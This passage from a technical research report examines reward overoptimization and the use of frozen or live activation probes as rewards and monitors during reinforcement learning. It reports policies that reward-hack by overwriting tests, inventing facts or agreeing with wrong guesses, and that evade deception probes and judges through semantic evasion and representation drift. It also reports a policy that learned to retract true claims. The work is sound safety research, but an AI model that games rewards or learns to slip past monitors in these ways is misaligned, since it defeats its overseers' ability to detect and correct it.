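Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data up to $n = 1{,}000$ and then checked it at up to 60,000. Its prediction held up, which is good evidence for the formula, at least in their set-up. The reinforcement-learning formula is less certain. Its slope is infinite at $d = 0$, so it cannot be right near the start of training. When Rafailov and colleagues fitted it to win rates for their methods, its error was half that of a quadratic in KL but about the same as that of a quadratic in $d$, so the rise and fall is better established than the exact curve.

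Reinforcement learning moves much further from the original policy, measured by KL divergence, than best-of-n does for the same improvement. Best-of-n always samples from the original policy, whereas each step of reinforcement learning starts from the previous step's policy, and some of that movement is unrelated to the reward. Gao and colleagues therefore warn against using KL divergence to compare the two methods. Their curves look much more alike when plotted against the proxy score, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* also found that people judged the two methods' outputs to be similar in quality at the same average reward.

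Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, ran a similar experiment with proxies trained on 20,000 comparisons. With ordinary reward models, the gold score began to fall early in reinforcement learning, while with best-of-n it levelled off or fell for some of the models once the KL divergence passed about 4.

Larger proxies were less prone to overoptimization. As the reward model grew, $b$ shrank smoothly for both methods, roughly logarithmically with parameter count. For reinforcement learning, $a$ stayed the same at every size, so in the fitted curves a larger reward model helped only by delaying and softening the decline. Neither policy size nor a KL penalty made much difference to overoptimization in these experiments.

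More data also helped, though less regularly. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Training on four times as many comparisons brought a substantial improvement, but going over the same comparisons four times brought none. Gao and colleagues also suspected that any two reward models with the same loss on held-out comparisons would withstand optimization equally well, whatever their size and data, but they found only weak evidence.

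One of their examples shows where the gold model does and does not match human judgment. When the policy was asked what is full of holes but still holds water, the answer the proxy scored highest out of 10 was "A sponge". Out of 100 it was a description of a tornado, which the proxy scored much higher than the sponge and the gold model scored much lower. Out of 30,000 it was an answer about potholes, which the gold model scored above the sponge. The curves measure agreement with the gold model, which is another reward model and differs somewhat from human judgment.

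### Why quality falls

Selecting on a noisy score always disappoints somewhat, but that alone doesn't make things worse. Let the score be true quality $X$ plus an independent error $Z$, both following the normal distribution with mean 0. Gao and colleagues derive that

$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid X + Z = s] = s\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X) + \mathrm{Var}(Z)}.$$

If quality varies four times as much as the error, 80% of any rise in the score is real, however high the score goes.

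The same holds for the two-feature probe of the last section, $s = 0.8c + 0.6k$. In ordinary answers, each extra unit of score comes with $1.34/1.864 \approx 0.72$ units of the concept $c$. A developer who selects among them by this score will keep getting better answers as long as the correlation between $c$ and $k$ persists. The score becomes unreliable when the policy can write answers in which $k$ is high and $c$ is not.

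True quality therefore declines only if errors get worse relative to it as the score rises. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to the reward model's failures on unfamiliar outputs. In their example, a reward model has learned to prefer longer answers, and the policy keeps lengthening them after this stops helping. This explanation fits the errors that fixed probes make on unfamiliar text, but the experiment used the gold model only to show that quality fell and did not isolate the cause.

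### How much optimization the data can support

Gao and colleagues did not find a clean law for the amount of training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. If $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ the KL divergence that the policy may use, the best achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}}.$$

They derive it from a model in which the true qualities of possible answers are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. The limit from $K$ comes from an inequality that holds for every $t > 0$:

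$$\text{gain} \le \frac{K}{t} + \frac{t\sigma^2}{2}.$$

The right-hand side is smallest at $t = \sqrt{2K}/\sigma$, where it equals $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. This explains why the earlier best-of-n curves initially rise with $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$.

$M$ limits the improvement because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ different answers and, in this model, carry no information about any others. If a fraction $p$ of answers is relevant to a given question, about $2pM$ of the compared answers can help, and the best of that many normal draws exceeds the average by at most about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log(2pM)}$. So $K$ should grow in step with $\log(pM)$. If $K$ is smaller, the policy misses some of the available improvement, and raising $K$ past this point adds nothing. For best-of-n, where the KL divergence is close to $\log n - 1$, the useful number of samples grows roughly in proportion to the number of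 comparisons.

To test the law, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and trained the full network of proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They increased $M$ from 600 to 300,000 and recorded each proxy's highest average gold score across sample counts up to 8,192. With the smallest proxy, a straight line in $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 80.3% for $\sqrt{M}$ and 57.1% for $M$. Since $\sqrt{\log M}$ grows by only 40% over this range, a 500-fold increase in data raises the peak score rather little.

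However, a line in $\log M$ explained 99.0%, and with noisy labels it did slightly better than $\sqrt{\log M}$ on the smallest proxy. With noiseless labels, the square root fit the larger proxies better. The experiments show that the benefit of data grows very slowly, but support for the square root itself comes more from the theory. The smooth fit also shows no sign of the threshold at 2,000 comparisons, perhaps because the proxies started from much newer pretrained models. The researchers obtained more comparisons by adding questions, always with 300 comparisons per question, so the law may reflect the variety of questions as much as the number of labels.

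The theory explains why gains stop but not why they reverse. The part of the proof showing that the bound is achievable uses a proxy whose score for an answer equals the answer's expected true quality given the data, so optimizing that proxy can never lower expected quality. Real reward models fall short of this ideal, especially on unfamiliar outputs, and the law does not predict how far optimization can go before this lowers true quality. The experiments locate the peak using the gold score, which developers normally don't have.

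Aouad and colleagues did not train a policy either. Besides best-of-n, they applied the tilting formula to a fixed pool of 8,192 answers per question. This reweighting reproduces the ideal effect of a KL penalty on those answers, but it cannot produce an answer outside the pool. A misread output with a probability of 0.01% would be missing from about 44% of such pools, but a policy in training can move towards it step by step.

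### The case for probes

The tilting formula and the KL divergence of best-of-n apply to any fixed score, including a frozen probe's. The measured curves come from full reward models, so a probe may behave differently. Prasad and colleagues expect a probe to learn fewer wrong rules than a full reward model.

Very small classifiers can pick up useful signals. *Mining Intrinsic Rewards from LLM Hidden States for Efficient Best-of-N Sampling* (2025) reduces the activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on maths problems to 50 numbers per solution. A linear classifier trained on those numbers distinguished correct from incorrect reasoning with about 80% accuracy at every layer.

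A linear probe is also predictable, because the data almost entirely determine the rule it learns. In *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained linear heads on frozen vision-language models from the Qwen3-VL family. The head for the 2-billion-parameter model has only 2,048 weights. With the network frozen and a penalty on large weights, the fitting problem has one solution. They tried 540 combinations of training settings, and every head was at least 99.5% accurate on familiar data. Picking the best of them on unfamiliar data changed the benchmark result by only 0.0003.

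Yang and colleagues compared the two designs by training one reward model in the ordinary way and another in which only the classifier on top could change. That classifier has a hidden layer, so it is more flexible than a linear probe. They tested both models on familiar comparisons and on two unfamiliar collections, HHH-Alignment and MT-Bench. The table gives the percentage of comparisons each model judged correctly.

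| Training comparisons | Network | Familiar data | HHH-Alignment | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | Frozen | 62.2 | 68.8 | 67.6 |
| 8,000 | Trained | 66.1 | 65.1 | 67.7 |
| 40,000 | Frozen | 63.9 | 68.6 | 68.2 |
| 40,000 | Trained | 68.8 | 70.3 | 69.1 |
| 400,000 | Frozen | 63.8 | 66.4 | 69.5 |
| 400,000 | Trained | 72.1 | 73.4 | 71.2 |

With 8,000 comparisons, the frozen network did better than the unfrozen one on one unfamiliar dataset and about equally well on the other. This supports using probes, since developers often have little labelled data. But fifty times as much data barely helped the frozen network, and it fell behind on every dataset. A small classifier can learn fewer wrong rules, but it may also be unable to learn the right one. Preferences are also too diffuse to read easily from pretrained features, so the gap might be smaller for a narrower concept such as factual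 accuracy.

### The search runs over outputs

The argument about fewer wrong rules concerns what a probe can learn from its training data, but overoptimization also depends on what the policy can find once the probe is fixed. The probe has few weights $w$ of its own, but its input comes from the whole frozen network, which has billions of weights, and the policy can try any text. Giving the probe fewer weights does not simplify the function that maps a text to its activations or reduce the number of texts the policy can try.

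*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) sets up a formal model that fits this case well. Each answer is a point in a $d$-dimensional space, and the true and learned rewards are both linear. The true reward depends only on a subspace with $k$ dimensions, where $k$ is much smaller than $d$. The learned reward agrees with it on that subspace, but any weight it puts on the other $d - k$ dimensions is error. The policy's answers can vary in all $d$ dimensions, so selection can favor answers that score higher because of this error.

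Even with a linear reader, the damage depends on which activations the policy can reach. If the answers follow a normal distribution and the part of the score outside the subspace is independent of the part inside, the formula for noisy scores applies, and true quality keeps rising as one draws more samples. Quality can still fall if unusual texts produce activations that don't follow the pattern of ordinary texts. Whether they do depends on the frozen network, so using a smaller classifier does not change it.

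Li and colleagues give the most direct evidence on small readers under selection. They trained two heads on separate parts of the same set of altered captions. The heads scored almost the same on one benchmark, 59.7% and 60.3%. On another, one head scored 72.0% at judging hallucinations and 63.4% at judging reasoning, while the other scored 78.4% and 56.8%. The heads had learned noticeably different rewards, although they used the same frozen features and had the same number of weights.

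Some heads learned the wrong rule. One head, trained to prefer human captions to the policy's own for the same pictures, scored 36% on the benchmark, worse than chance. When choosing among the policy's captions, it picked ones with more hallucinations in every setting tested. Human captions differ from the policy's in style and length as well as accuracy, and with 2,048 weights the head could learn those differences too.

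Better-designed heads were not reliable selectors either. Li and colleagues drew 16 captions per picture and used each head to pick one. The heads trained on altered captions picked captions no better than the one the model writes without sampling, although the pools contained much better ones. On a set of hard questions about pictures, two heads beat a majority vote, by 7.2 and 10.8 points, but so did taking the answer with the highest probability under the untrained network. In a test on generated images, a head trained only on captions had to choose among 12 candidates, and it did 6.5 points worse than a random choice. This test involved a large shift, from judging text to judging pictures, and shows how poorly a probe can perform on unfamiliar outputs.

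A further experiment suggests that the head's size was not the problem. Li and colleagues retrained the same kind of head on the policy's own outputs, which an automatic check had labelled right or wrong. Selecting outputs with the new head lowered the share of captions that mention absent objects by 5.1 points, even though the head scored worse on the benchmark than the ones it replaced. The same check supplied the caption labels and measured the result, so part of the improvement may be specific to that check.

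### What carries over to probes

These experiments show that selection with a frozen probe can fail, but they cover only a small part of the range of optimization tested in the reward-model studies. Choosing from 16 samples corresponds to a KL divergence of 1.8, while Gao and colleagues went to about 10. Li and colleagues say their failure appears before any optimization pressure builds up. We are borrowing from reward models when we assume that true quality under a probe rises and then falls, and when we assume where it peaks.

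The effect of size is unclear for probes. A reward model has a single size, but a probe consists of a small classifier on top of a large network, and developers can vary the size of each separately. In the vision-language experiments, larger frozen networks gave more accurate probes, with scores on one benchmark rising from 66.9% at 2 billion parameters to 72.4% at 32 billion. But on the hard questions, the probe on the 2-billion-parameter network did 3.6 points better at selecting answers than the probe on the 8-billion-parameter network.

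The law for data is doubtful too. Its upper limit applies however the reader learns from the comparisons, so it covers probes as well, within the assumptions of the model. But a probe may not get near that limit, because the frozen classifier gained little from 400,000 comparisons. Yang and colleagues measured the classifier's accuracy, not its behaviour under optimization, so their result is a reason for caution but doesn't refute the law.

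More best-of-n experiments would not settle the question for reinforcement learning, because best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, whereas the size of a training update also depends on the gaps between them. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a reward model that ranks all outputs correctly is always optimal for best-of-n but can do worse than a less accurate one in reinforcement learning. In the example of the two answers about Rome, a reader that scored the true answer 0.501 and the false one 0.500 would rank them perfectly, yet the gradient would be 0.00025 instead of 0.175. A probe can therefore do very well in best-of-n tests and still train a policy slowly, or in a direction set mainly by the few outputs on which its scores differ widely.

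## Language-model experiments with probe rewards

The main language-model test of reinforcement learning with a frozen probe is the hallucination experiment by Prasad and colleagues. They call their method reinforcement learning from feature rewards and report that Gemma-3-12B-IT became 58% less likely to hallucinate. Only 10 of those 58 points come from the trained policy's own answers, and the rest depend on components that run alongside it.

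### Where the 58% comes from

The reward probes score only interventions, not whole answers. An intervention is a short passage, about 180 tokens on average, that the policy writes separately when the monitoring probes flag a claim as likely false. For example, if the policy had claimed that the Romans were fighting Persia in 66 CE, a good correction would name the Judaean revolt, and a good retraction would withdraw the claim about Persia specifically.

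After training, the same system can run while the policy writes. It inserts each intervention after the flagged claim, and the policy continues from there. Prasad and colleagues again used Gemini, this time to count the remaining false claims. The overall reduction in the table also counts claims that an intervention fixed or properly withdrew, and subtracts true claims that it wrongly challenged.

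| Set-up | False claims per answer | Overall reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Original model alone | 17.5 | 0% |
| Trained policy alone | 15.8 | 10% |
| Original model, interventions inserted | 13.0 | 31% |
| Trained policy, interventions inserted | 9.7 | 57% |
| Trained policy, best of 32 interventions inserted | 9.6 | 58% |

Of the 58 points, 10 come from the policy's own answers, 35 from the effect of inserted interventions on the text that follows them, and 13 from the claims that interventions resolved. The 35 points are surprising, and they arise because a policy that has just read a correction in its own answer makes fewer false claims afterwards. The original model gets 31 points from the same intervention process without any training, so training and best-of-32 selection together added 27.

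The 10-point improvement is a side effect, because the reward never applied to ordinary answers. It suggests that practice in correcting errors also helps the policy make fewer of them. But it is weak evidence about exploitation, since the policy could not earn reward by misleading the reader on those answers.

The interventions are more informative. The next table gives the share of correctly flagged false claims that a single intervention fixed or properly retracted, as graded by Gemini and averaged over three training runs.

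| Training step | Fixed | Retracted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.2% | 12.9% | 17.1% |
| 60 | 2.6% | 50.3% | 52.9% |
| 96 | 9.9% | 20.9% | 30.8% |
| 180 | 12.4% | 31.9% | 44.4% |
| 300 | 13.5% | 42.8% | 56.3% |
| 360 | 16.5% | 35.7% | 52.2% |

By step 60 the policy had mostly learned to retract, which is easier than supplying the right fact. The pipeline lowers the reward for retractions whenever they exceed 40% of interventions, which pushed the policy back towards corrections. The final total was three times the initial one, so training against the frozen probes improved true quality as judged by Gemini. A shift in the balance between retractions and corrections is the simplest explanation for the drop after step 300, since corrections were still improving, but the drop could also be an early sign of overoptimization.

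Prasad and colleagues also tried selection without training. They sampled up to 256 interventions from the original model for each claim, took the most common action, and used the probes to pick the best intervention of that kind. The total success rate rose from 17% to 34% and was still rising at 256 samples. Ordinary best-of-256 selection has a KL divergence of about 4.5, well above that of the best-of-16 tests of probes on vision-language models. Selection using Gemma's written ratings of the same interventions reached only 22%. In an earlier version of the project, a policy they trained on Gemma's written ratings hallucinated more than before. They did not repeat that run with the final method, but the result suggests that the probes extracted information that the same network's written ratings did not reliably express.

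### Checks for exploitation

The trained policy's answers contained 63.4 checkable claims on average, compared with 63.6 for the original model, so it did not reduce its false claims by claiming less. In a blind comparison of 999 pairs of answers, Gemini chose the trained policy's answer 50.9% of the time, so overall quality had not noticeably changed. Scores on ten standard benchmarks stayed within about one point of the original model's, except for a two-point drop on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

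These checks rule out some crude failures, but they mostly cover ordinary text. If the policy had learned to exploit the reward probes, the damage would appear first in the interventions.

Another check used the probes to choose among 32 interventions from the trained policy, once with the policy's activations and once with the original model's. The chosen interventions succeeded 55.3% and 55.5% of the time, respectively. This confirms little drift, but it cannot detect semantic evasion, because an intervention that misleads the probe in both networks would be chosen both times.

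The clearest harm is that the trained policy abandoned nearly all the true claims that the monitoring probes wrongly flagged. About one in eight flagged claims was true. The policy maintained 37% of these true claims before training and about 0.1% after. If the monitor had wrongly flagged the correct answer about Judaea, the trained policy would almost certainly have withdrawn or "corrected" it.

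This happens because the reward gives credit only for corrections and retractions. Prasad and colleagues also trained the reward probes only on interventions about false claims, so interventions about true claims were off-distribution. The monitor wrongly flags only about 1.3 claims per answer, and the 58% already accounts for the resulting errors. Still, the policy learned to do what the reward favored, even where that reduced accuracy.

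Inserted interventions occasionally ruined an answer. In one answer, the policy wrongly stated that it had never heard of the court case it was describing, then kept retracting everything else it wrote about it. Prasad and colleagues found such behaviour in about 3% of answers.

### What the Gemma experiment leaves open

The original Gemma's written judgments of each intervention could override the frozen probes. An illegible or badly formatted intervention received −0.2. One that was vague, or whose action did not match the policy's stated choice, received 0. The rest received a probe score, clipped to between 0.1 and 0.95. A strange text that scored highly on the probe would therefore often have received no positive reward. These judgments probably helped, but Prasad and colleagues did not evaluate a configuration that isolates their effect. They also did not train a policy against a live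 reader for comparison, so the experiment does not show how much freezing contributed.

Two details of the reward also reduce the incentive to exploit errors. Prasad and colleagues divide scores by their standard deviation across a whole batch, not within each group, so a 0.01 gain from a misreading stays small even when all the other interventions for that claim score alike. The upper limit of 0.95 also leaves little room above a good correction. One good correction in their paper scored 0.941, so a misread one could beat it by only about 0.01. With an advantage that small, the penalty at which misread outputs take over in the earlier example would fall from 0.033 to about 0.001.

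The incentive to exploit the probe is larger when the policy cannot produce the right answer. A retraction can earn at most about 0.62, because the pipeline scales its score down, while a correction can earn up to 0.95. A wrong correction that the probe scores as correct therefore earns a higher reward than an honest retraction, and the target of 60% corrections adds to this incentive. After training, 48% of interventions on real errors still failed. Prasad and colleagues print one failed correction that scored 0.785. Comparing the share of failures that score this high before and after training would measure exploitation much more directly than counting claims per answer.

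Gemini supplied both the labels for the probes and the final evaluation. If it tends to accept a certain kind of wrong correction, the probes will learn to score that kind highly, the policy will write more of it, and the final evaluation will score it as an improvement. The researchers checked over 500 randomly chosen examples by hand, using their own web searches, which makes a large failure unlikely. Using a different grader for the final evaluation would have been a stronger safeguard.

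The amount of optimization the probes withstood depends on how it is measured. Training scored 32,768 interventions per step for 360 steps, or nearly 12 million in total, enough for an error that occurs once in 10,000 to turn up more than 1,000 times. Yet the policy's ordinary answers changed little, with an average KL divergence of 0.013 to 0.019 per token on factual claims. The interventions probably changed more, since the reward applied to them. The share of errors fixed was still rising when training stopped, and Prasad and colleagues tested only one size of model, so their caution about further training is justified.

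### Penalties computed from a live policy

Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) ran a more adversarial test in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*. Reward hacking means earning a high reward without doing the intended task. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model from Alibaba, in three environments, each with a loophole. In the coding environment, the policy can replace the function that tests its program. In the medical environment, it gets half marks for agreeing with a patient's wrong guess. In the biography environment, the amount of detail counts double, so the policy can raise its reward by inventing facts. The researchers ran each set-up with ten seeds, which differ mainly in the order of the training data.

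Wong and colleagues trained a probe on examples of deception from unrelated tasks, then used it to penalize a policy in a coding environment. A program earned 3 points for passing the tests and 0.5 for compiling, and lost 3 if the probe flagged it. The probe read the activations of the policy itself, and its verdict entered the reward only as a number, so no gradients passed through the probe. The researchers chose this setup because they consider it the most realistic for large training runs, and they note that in many earlier experiments the probe read a frozen copy instead.

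In most runs, the policy learned to cheat anyway. To find out how, Wong and colleagues also ran the policy's outputs through the original model, which separates semantic evasion from representation drift, as in the decomposition at the start. In every run with a probe penalty, semantic evasion came first. Representation drift began only after cheating had become the dominant behaviour.

This order matters for frozen readers because a frozen copy would have removed the drift but still given the first-stage outputs the same wrong scores. Its later effect is harder to guess. It would have kept penalizing any output that escaped only through drift, and the policy might then have returned to honest programs or found more outputs that the original model misread.

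The drift is a little surprising because the penalty was a scalar. It was concentrated around layer 22, which the probe read, with some at layer 18 and none at layer 9. When Wong and colleagues dropped flagged outputs from training and imposed no penalty, the probe showed no drift, so ordinary training in this environment does not by itself explain it. Perhaps reinforcing an output also strengthens the internal state that produced it, which would gradually favour states with low probe scores. Whatever the mechanism, keeping gradients out of the probe is not enough to protect a probe that reads the model's activations during training.

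In one run the policy never cheated, but its representations still drifted. Its probe had a low threshold and initially flagged about 60% of honest outputs. By step 400 it flagged almost none. Wong and colleagues then tested the probe on a fixed collection of cheating programs. The probe caught 89% of them when applied to the original model's activations, which a frozen reader would use, and 48% when applied to the trained policy's activations. The policy's outputs would not have alerted a developer to this loss.

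### Random errors and systematic errors

Wong and colleagues also built simulated monitors that are given the correct label but return the wrong verdict at random. Because the errors are random, the policy can't learn a kind of output that reliably escapes detection. Simulated monitors with 70% and 90% accuracy did as well as or better than real monitors of the same or higher accuracy, both at preventing cheating and at preserving performance.

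Accuracy combines two error rates, so one might suspect that the real monitors simply missed more cheating. We can check this with the rewards. Let $q$ be the share of cheating programs that a monitor flags, $f$ the share of honest programs it flags, and $p$ the chance that an honest attempt succeeds. Cheating earns $3.5 - 3q$ on average, and an honest attempt earns $0.5 + 3p - 3f$. The advantage of cheating is

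$$3\,[(1-p) - (q-f)].$$

Wong and colleagues put $p$ at about 0.35 when cheating begins to spread. The table applies the formula to their error rates from before training, including those of a language-model judge, Qwen3 235B, which read the programs as text.

| Monitor | Accuracy | Cheating flagged | Honest programs flagged | Advantage of cheating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, 90% | 90% | 90% | 10% | −0.45 |
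| Simulated, 70% | 70% | 70% | 30% | +0.75 |
| Deception probe | 76% | 51% | 10% | +0.71 |
| Language-model judge | 86% | 67% | 4% | +0.04 |

The deception probe initially creates almost the same incentives as the 70% simulation. The probe missed half of all cheating before any adaptation, which can explain much of its failure. The judge's failure is harder to explain by initial errors, because it should have worked much better than the 70% simulation if its error rates had stayed constant, but it did not. Its accuracy fell by 43% over the three runs that Wong and colleagues examined.

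That fall is relevant to frozen readers because the judge's weights never changed. The judge had far more parameters than the policy, which could influence it only through text. Three other judges that were not used in training lost between 30% and 34% of their accuracy on the same outputs, so the policy had evidently found weaknesses that several fixed networks share. A judge that answers in words differs from a probe, but freezing a probe would not make its errors less systematic, since a frozen reader gives a particular text the same wrong score every time.

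### A probe built from the policy's own cheating

Wong and colleagues got better results by training a new probe on outputs from three runs in which the policy had learned to cheat without a monitor. Its AUC was 0.98, compared with 0.84 for the deception probe on the same kind of data. When used as a penalty, the new probe suppressed cheating on the three seeds that had supplied its training data and on the seven others.

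The drift was 0.00 on the original three seeds, with a confidence interval from −0.01 to 0.01, but on the new seeds it lowered scores by 0.32 on average, at least as much as with the deception probe. Since the seeds differ mainly in the order of the problems, the probe seems to have fitted the course of the three original runs very closely. Few developers could afford to run their training several times to build a probe for an exact repetition.

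The more useful result for frozen probes is that a probe trained on the relevant behaviour limited cheating on new seeds even as the probe drifted. A frozen version might do at least as well, although nobody has tested one in this environment.

Wong and colleagues also varied the strength of the penalty. Weak penalties failed to prevent cheating, and the policy kept cheating despite them. Strong penalties suppressed cheating but were associated with more drift. At the highest weight, with a penalty proportional to the probe's score, 40% of runs collapsed into trivial or meaningless programs that earned little reward but avoided the penalty. Drift in those runs was very large, averaging −0.62, so a frozen reader might have flagged more of the empty programs. But some garbled outputs escaped detection without any drift. The legibility requirement in the Gemma experiment guards against this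 kind of output.

### An arithmetic probe with almost no errors

*Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier* (Yeung and Ramaswamy, 2026), a Stanford course project, gives a small, informal example of how little a high AUC guarantees. It used the much smaller Qwen2.5-0.5B on a game in which the player combines three or four numbers to reach a target, and a program can check each solution exactly. After ordinary training on that check, a linear probe at the end of the model's reasoning separated correct from incorrect solutions with an AUC of 0.98.

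Using the probe to choose the best of 16 solutions raised accuracy from 54.9% to 67.0%. But using its score as the reward lowered accuracy by 25 points in a run that started from the same trained model and by 22 points in a run that started from an earlier version. In the run from the trained model, the decline began only around step 40. Yeung and Ramaswamy attribute the decline to features of style and structure that had accompanied correct solutions in the probe's training data.

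The probe read the policy's own activations, so drift may explain some of the failure. Another test gives weak evidence of this. Before training on the probe, pushing the model's activations along the probe's direction affected accuracy no more than pushing them in a random direction. After training, pushing them along the probe's direction had a modest effect, which suggests that training had changed how the model used that direction.

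Multiplying the probe's score by the result of the exact check prevented the collapse, because a wrong solution then earned almost nothing regardless of its style. This fix requires a fast, reliable check, and developers mostly want probe rewards for tasks that lack one. The project trained only the smallest model against the probe, so its exact figures are weak evidence.

### Why the results differ

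The experiments differ in model, task, training algorithm and type of reader all at once. The table shows that neither the type of reader nor the probe's AUC explains the outcomes.

| Experiment | Reader | AUC on the task | Other rewards | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrections, Prasad and colleagues | Frozen | 0.88 | None for false claims | Successful interventions rose from 17% to 52% |
| Coding with deception probe, Wong and colleagues | Live | 0.84 | Passing tests, even by cheating | Most runs cheated |
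| Coding with in-domain probe, Wong and colleagues | Live | 0.98 | Passing tests, even by cheating | Cheating suppressed, with drift on new seeds |
| Biographies, Wong and colleagues | Live | 0.68 | Detail, counted double | Little or no reduction in false claims |
| Arithmetic, Yeung and Ramaswamy | Live | 0.98 | None | Accuracy fell by 22 to 25 points |

Freezing the probe could explain why the Gemma experiment showed no damage from drift, but it cannot explain why the policy improved. The coding runs began to fail before drift set in, when a frozen probe would have been just as wrong.

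This is partly explained by how easily the policy can find good behaviour. The original Gemma already produced a successful intervention 17% of the time, so a group of 32 attempts contained about five good examples on average, and properly withdrawing a specific claim requires no new knowledge. Honest successes are rarer on hard programming problems. Wong and colleagues isolated this factor by changing only the problems. Without a monitor, the policy learned to cheat in every run when its starting success rate was 20%, but in only 60% of runs when it was 49%, and doubling the training barely changed the 60% figure. Easier problems also reduced cheating in runs with a monitor.

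But ready access to good behaviour did not stop the arithmetic policy from getting worse. It already solved more than half of its problems when training on the probe began. By then the probe ranked most correct solutions above most wrong ones, so many of the remaining differences in score may have reflected style more than correctness. Training continued to reward those differences because no other reward counterbalanced the probe score.

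The probe's share of the reward can therefore be too large or too small. If the probe is the whole reward, its errors can eventually determine everything the policy learns, as they seem to have done in the arithmetic experiment, while a small probe penalty may not change the policy's behaviour. It also matters whether another part of the reward favours the bad behaviour. A cheating program in the coding environment earned 3 points whenever the probe failed to detect it, and an invented fact in a biography raised the score for detail. No part of the Gemma reward favoured false statements as such, so the policy gained from a wrong correction only if the probe misclassified it.

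The two experiments on hallucination are the most comparable. Prasad and colleagues fitted their reward probes to more than 600,000 labelled interventions, which the same model had written in response to the same kinds of question. Wong and colleagues used a hallucination probe trained on an existing dataset. It caught 68% of hallucinations in its training data but only about 30% of those that emerged as the policy learned to invent facts. Their best version with this probe reduced reward hacking by only 9 percentage points. That version dropped flagged answers and imposed no penalty. The same approach had prevented drift in the coding environment, so the probe's errors on unfamiliar text are a likelier cause of the small reduction than drift.

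Good coverage of the policy's likely outputs therefore seems to have mattered more than a high AUC on a test set. However, coverage can worsen during training. The Gemma probes were trained on the original model's interventions, and every update made the policy's interventions a little less like those. This did little visible harm over 360 steps, but Prasad and colleagues leave open whether it would over a much longer run. A harder test of freezing itself would be to repeat Wong and colleagues' probe penalties in their public coding environment, using a frozen copy of Qwen3-4B and the same ten seeds. This would show how much of the cheating depended on drift.

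## Image generators and robots scored by fixed internal features

Frozen probes are easier to study in image generation than in language because researchers have run several training algorithms against the same probe. It is the aesthetic predictor released by LAION, a group that publishes open datasets and models.

### The aesthetic predictor

The predictor rates how attractive a picture is on a scale from 1 to 10. It takes its input from CLIP, a network that matches images to text by turning each into a vector, called an embedding, so that a picture and a fitting caption get similar vectors. As Black, Janner and colleagues (2023) explain in *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, the predictor is a linear model trained on 176,000 human ratings. Its score for an image $x$ is

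$$s(x) = w^\top e(x) + b,$$

where $e(x)$ is CLIP's embedding of the image. This is the linear probe from the start of the report, except that it reads CLIP's output and not a hidden layer. Clark, Vicol and colleagues (2023), in *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards*, describe the predictor as a feedforward network, which could be somewhat more flexible. On either description, the predictor and CLIP together form a frozen reader, and the policy is a separate image generator.

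The predictor receives the image without the prompt, so a picture of a dog gets the same score whether the user asked for a dog or a fox. The pictures that people rated highest were mostly artwork, so anything that distinguishes artwork from photographs helps predict a high rating.

### Training on the score or through it

Both 2023 papers trained Stable Diffusion, an open image generator. It begins with random noise and removes it over 50 steps, and at each step the network computes a slightly cleaner image from the current one and the prompt. Black and colleagues sample each step from a normal distribution whose mean the network computes, so the probability of each step has an exact formula. Their method, DDPO (denoising diffusion policy optimization), treats the steps as a series of actions and rewards all of them with the score of the finished image $x_0$:

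$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[\, r(x_0, c) \sum_t \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x_{t-1} \mid x_t, c) \right].$$

Here $c$ is the prompt and $x_t$ is the image with $t$ steps left. The gradient is the same as for a language policy, except that a sum over denoising steps replaces the single log-probability. The reader outputs one number per image.

Clark and colleagues use more of the reader. Their method, DRaFT (direct reward fine-tuning), differentiates the score with respect to the image and then the image with respect to the generator's weights:

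$$\nabla_\theta\, r(x_0, c) = \left(\frac{\partial x_0}{\partial \theta}\right)^{\!\top} \nabla_{x_0} r(x_0, c).$$

A 512-by-512-pixel colour image contains 786,432 numbers, and the last factor gives the direction to change each one to raise the score. DDPO has to estimate these directions by comparing the scores of many images. DRaFT thus shows that passing gradients through a frozen reader works in practice.

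Passing the gradient back through all 50 steps worked poorly because the gradients grew very large. Clark and colleagues got better results with less compute by differentiating only through the last step, a method they call DRaFT-1. All the steps share the same weights, so the update still changed every step.

DDPO reached an aesthetic score of 7.4 after 50,000 scored images, according to corrected results that Black and colleagues supplied after finding a bug in their reward code. Clark and colleagues report that DRaFT maximizes the score more than 200 times faster than DDPO. If speed is measured in scored images, DRaFT would need fewer than 250.

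### What the images looked like

Under DDPO, natural-looking pictures of animals turned into artistic drawings. Black and colleagues did not study what happens to the aesthetic reward beyond that point. For each method, they hand-picked the last version of the generator before it began to deteriorate.

Their examples of excessive training come from other rewards. When the reward was the size of the compressed image file, the generator eventually produced noise with no recognizable content. Another reward measured how well a description of the image by LLaVA, a fixed vision-language model, matched the prompt. When prompts asked for a certain number of animals, the generator drew the wrong number but learned to add garbled text that resembled the requested number. LLaVA is not a probe, but this is a clear case of semantic evasion, since a person would see the error at once.

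Clark and colleagues optimized the aesthetic reward further. The images improved at first, then collapsed into very similar pictures with high scores. To prevent this, they tried dropout, which switches off a random part of the aesthetic classifier each time it scores an image. Even with 95% switched off, the images lost their variety. This is probably because random changes to the classifier average out over many updates, while CLIP's features and the kinds of image that score well on them stay the same.

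### Lost content and lost variety

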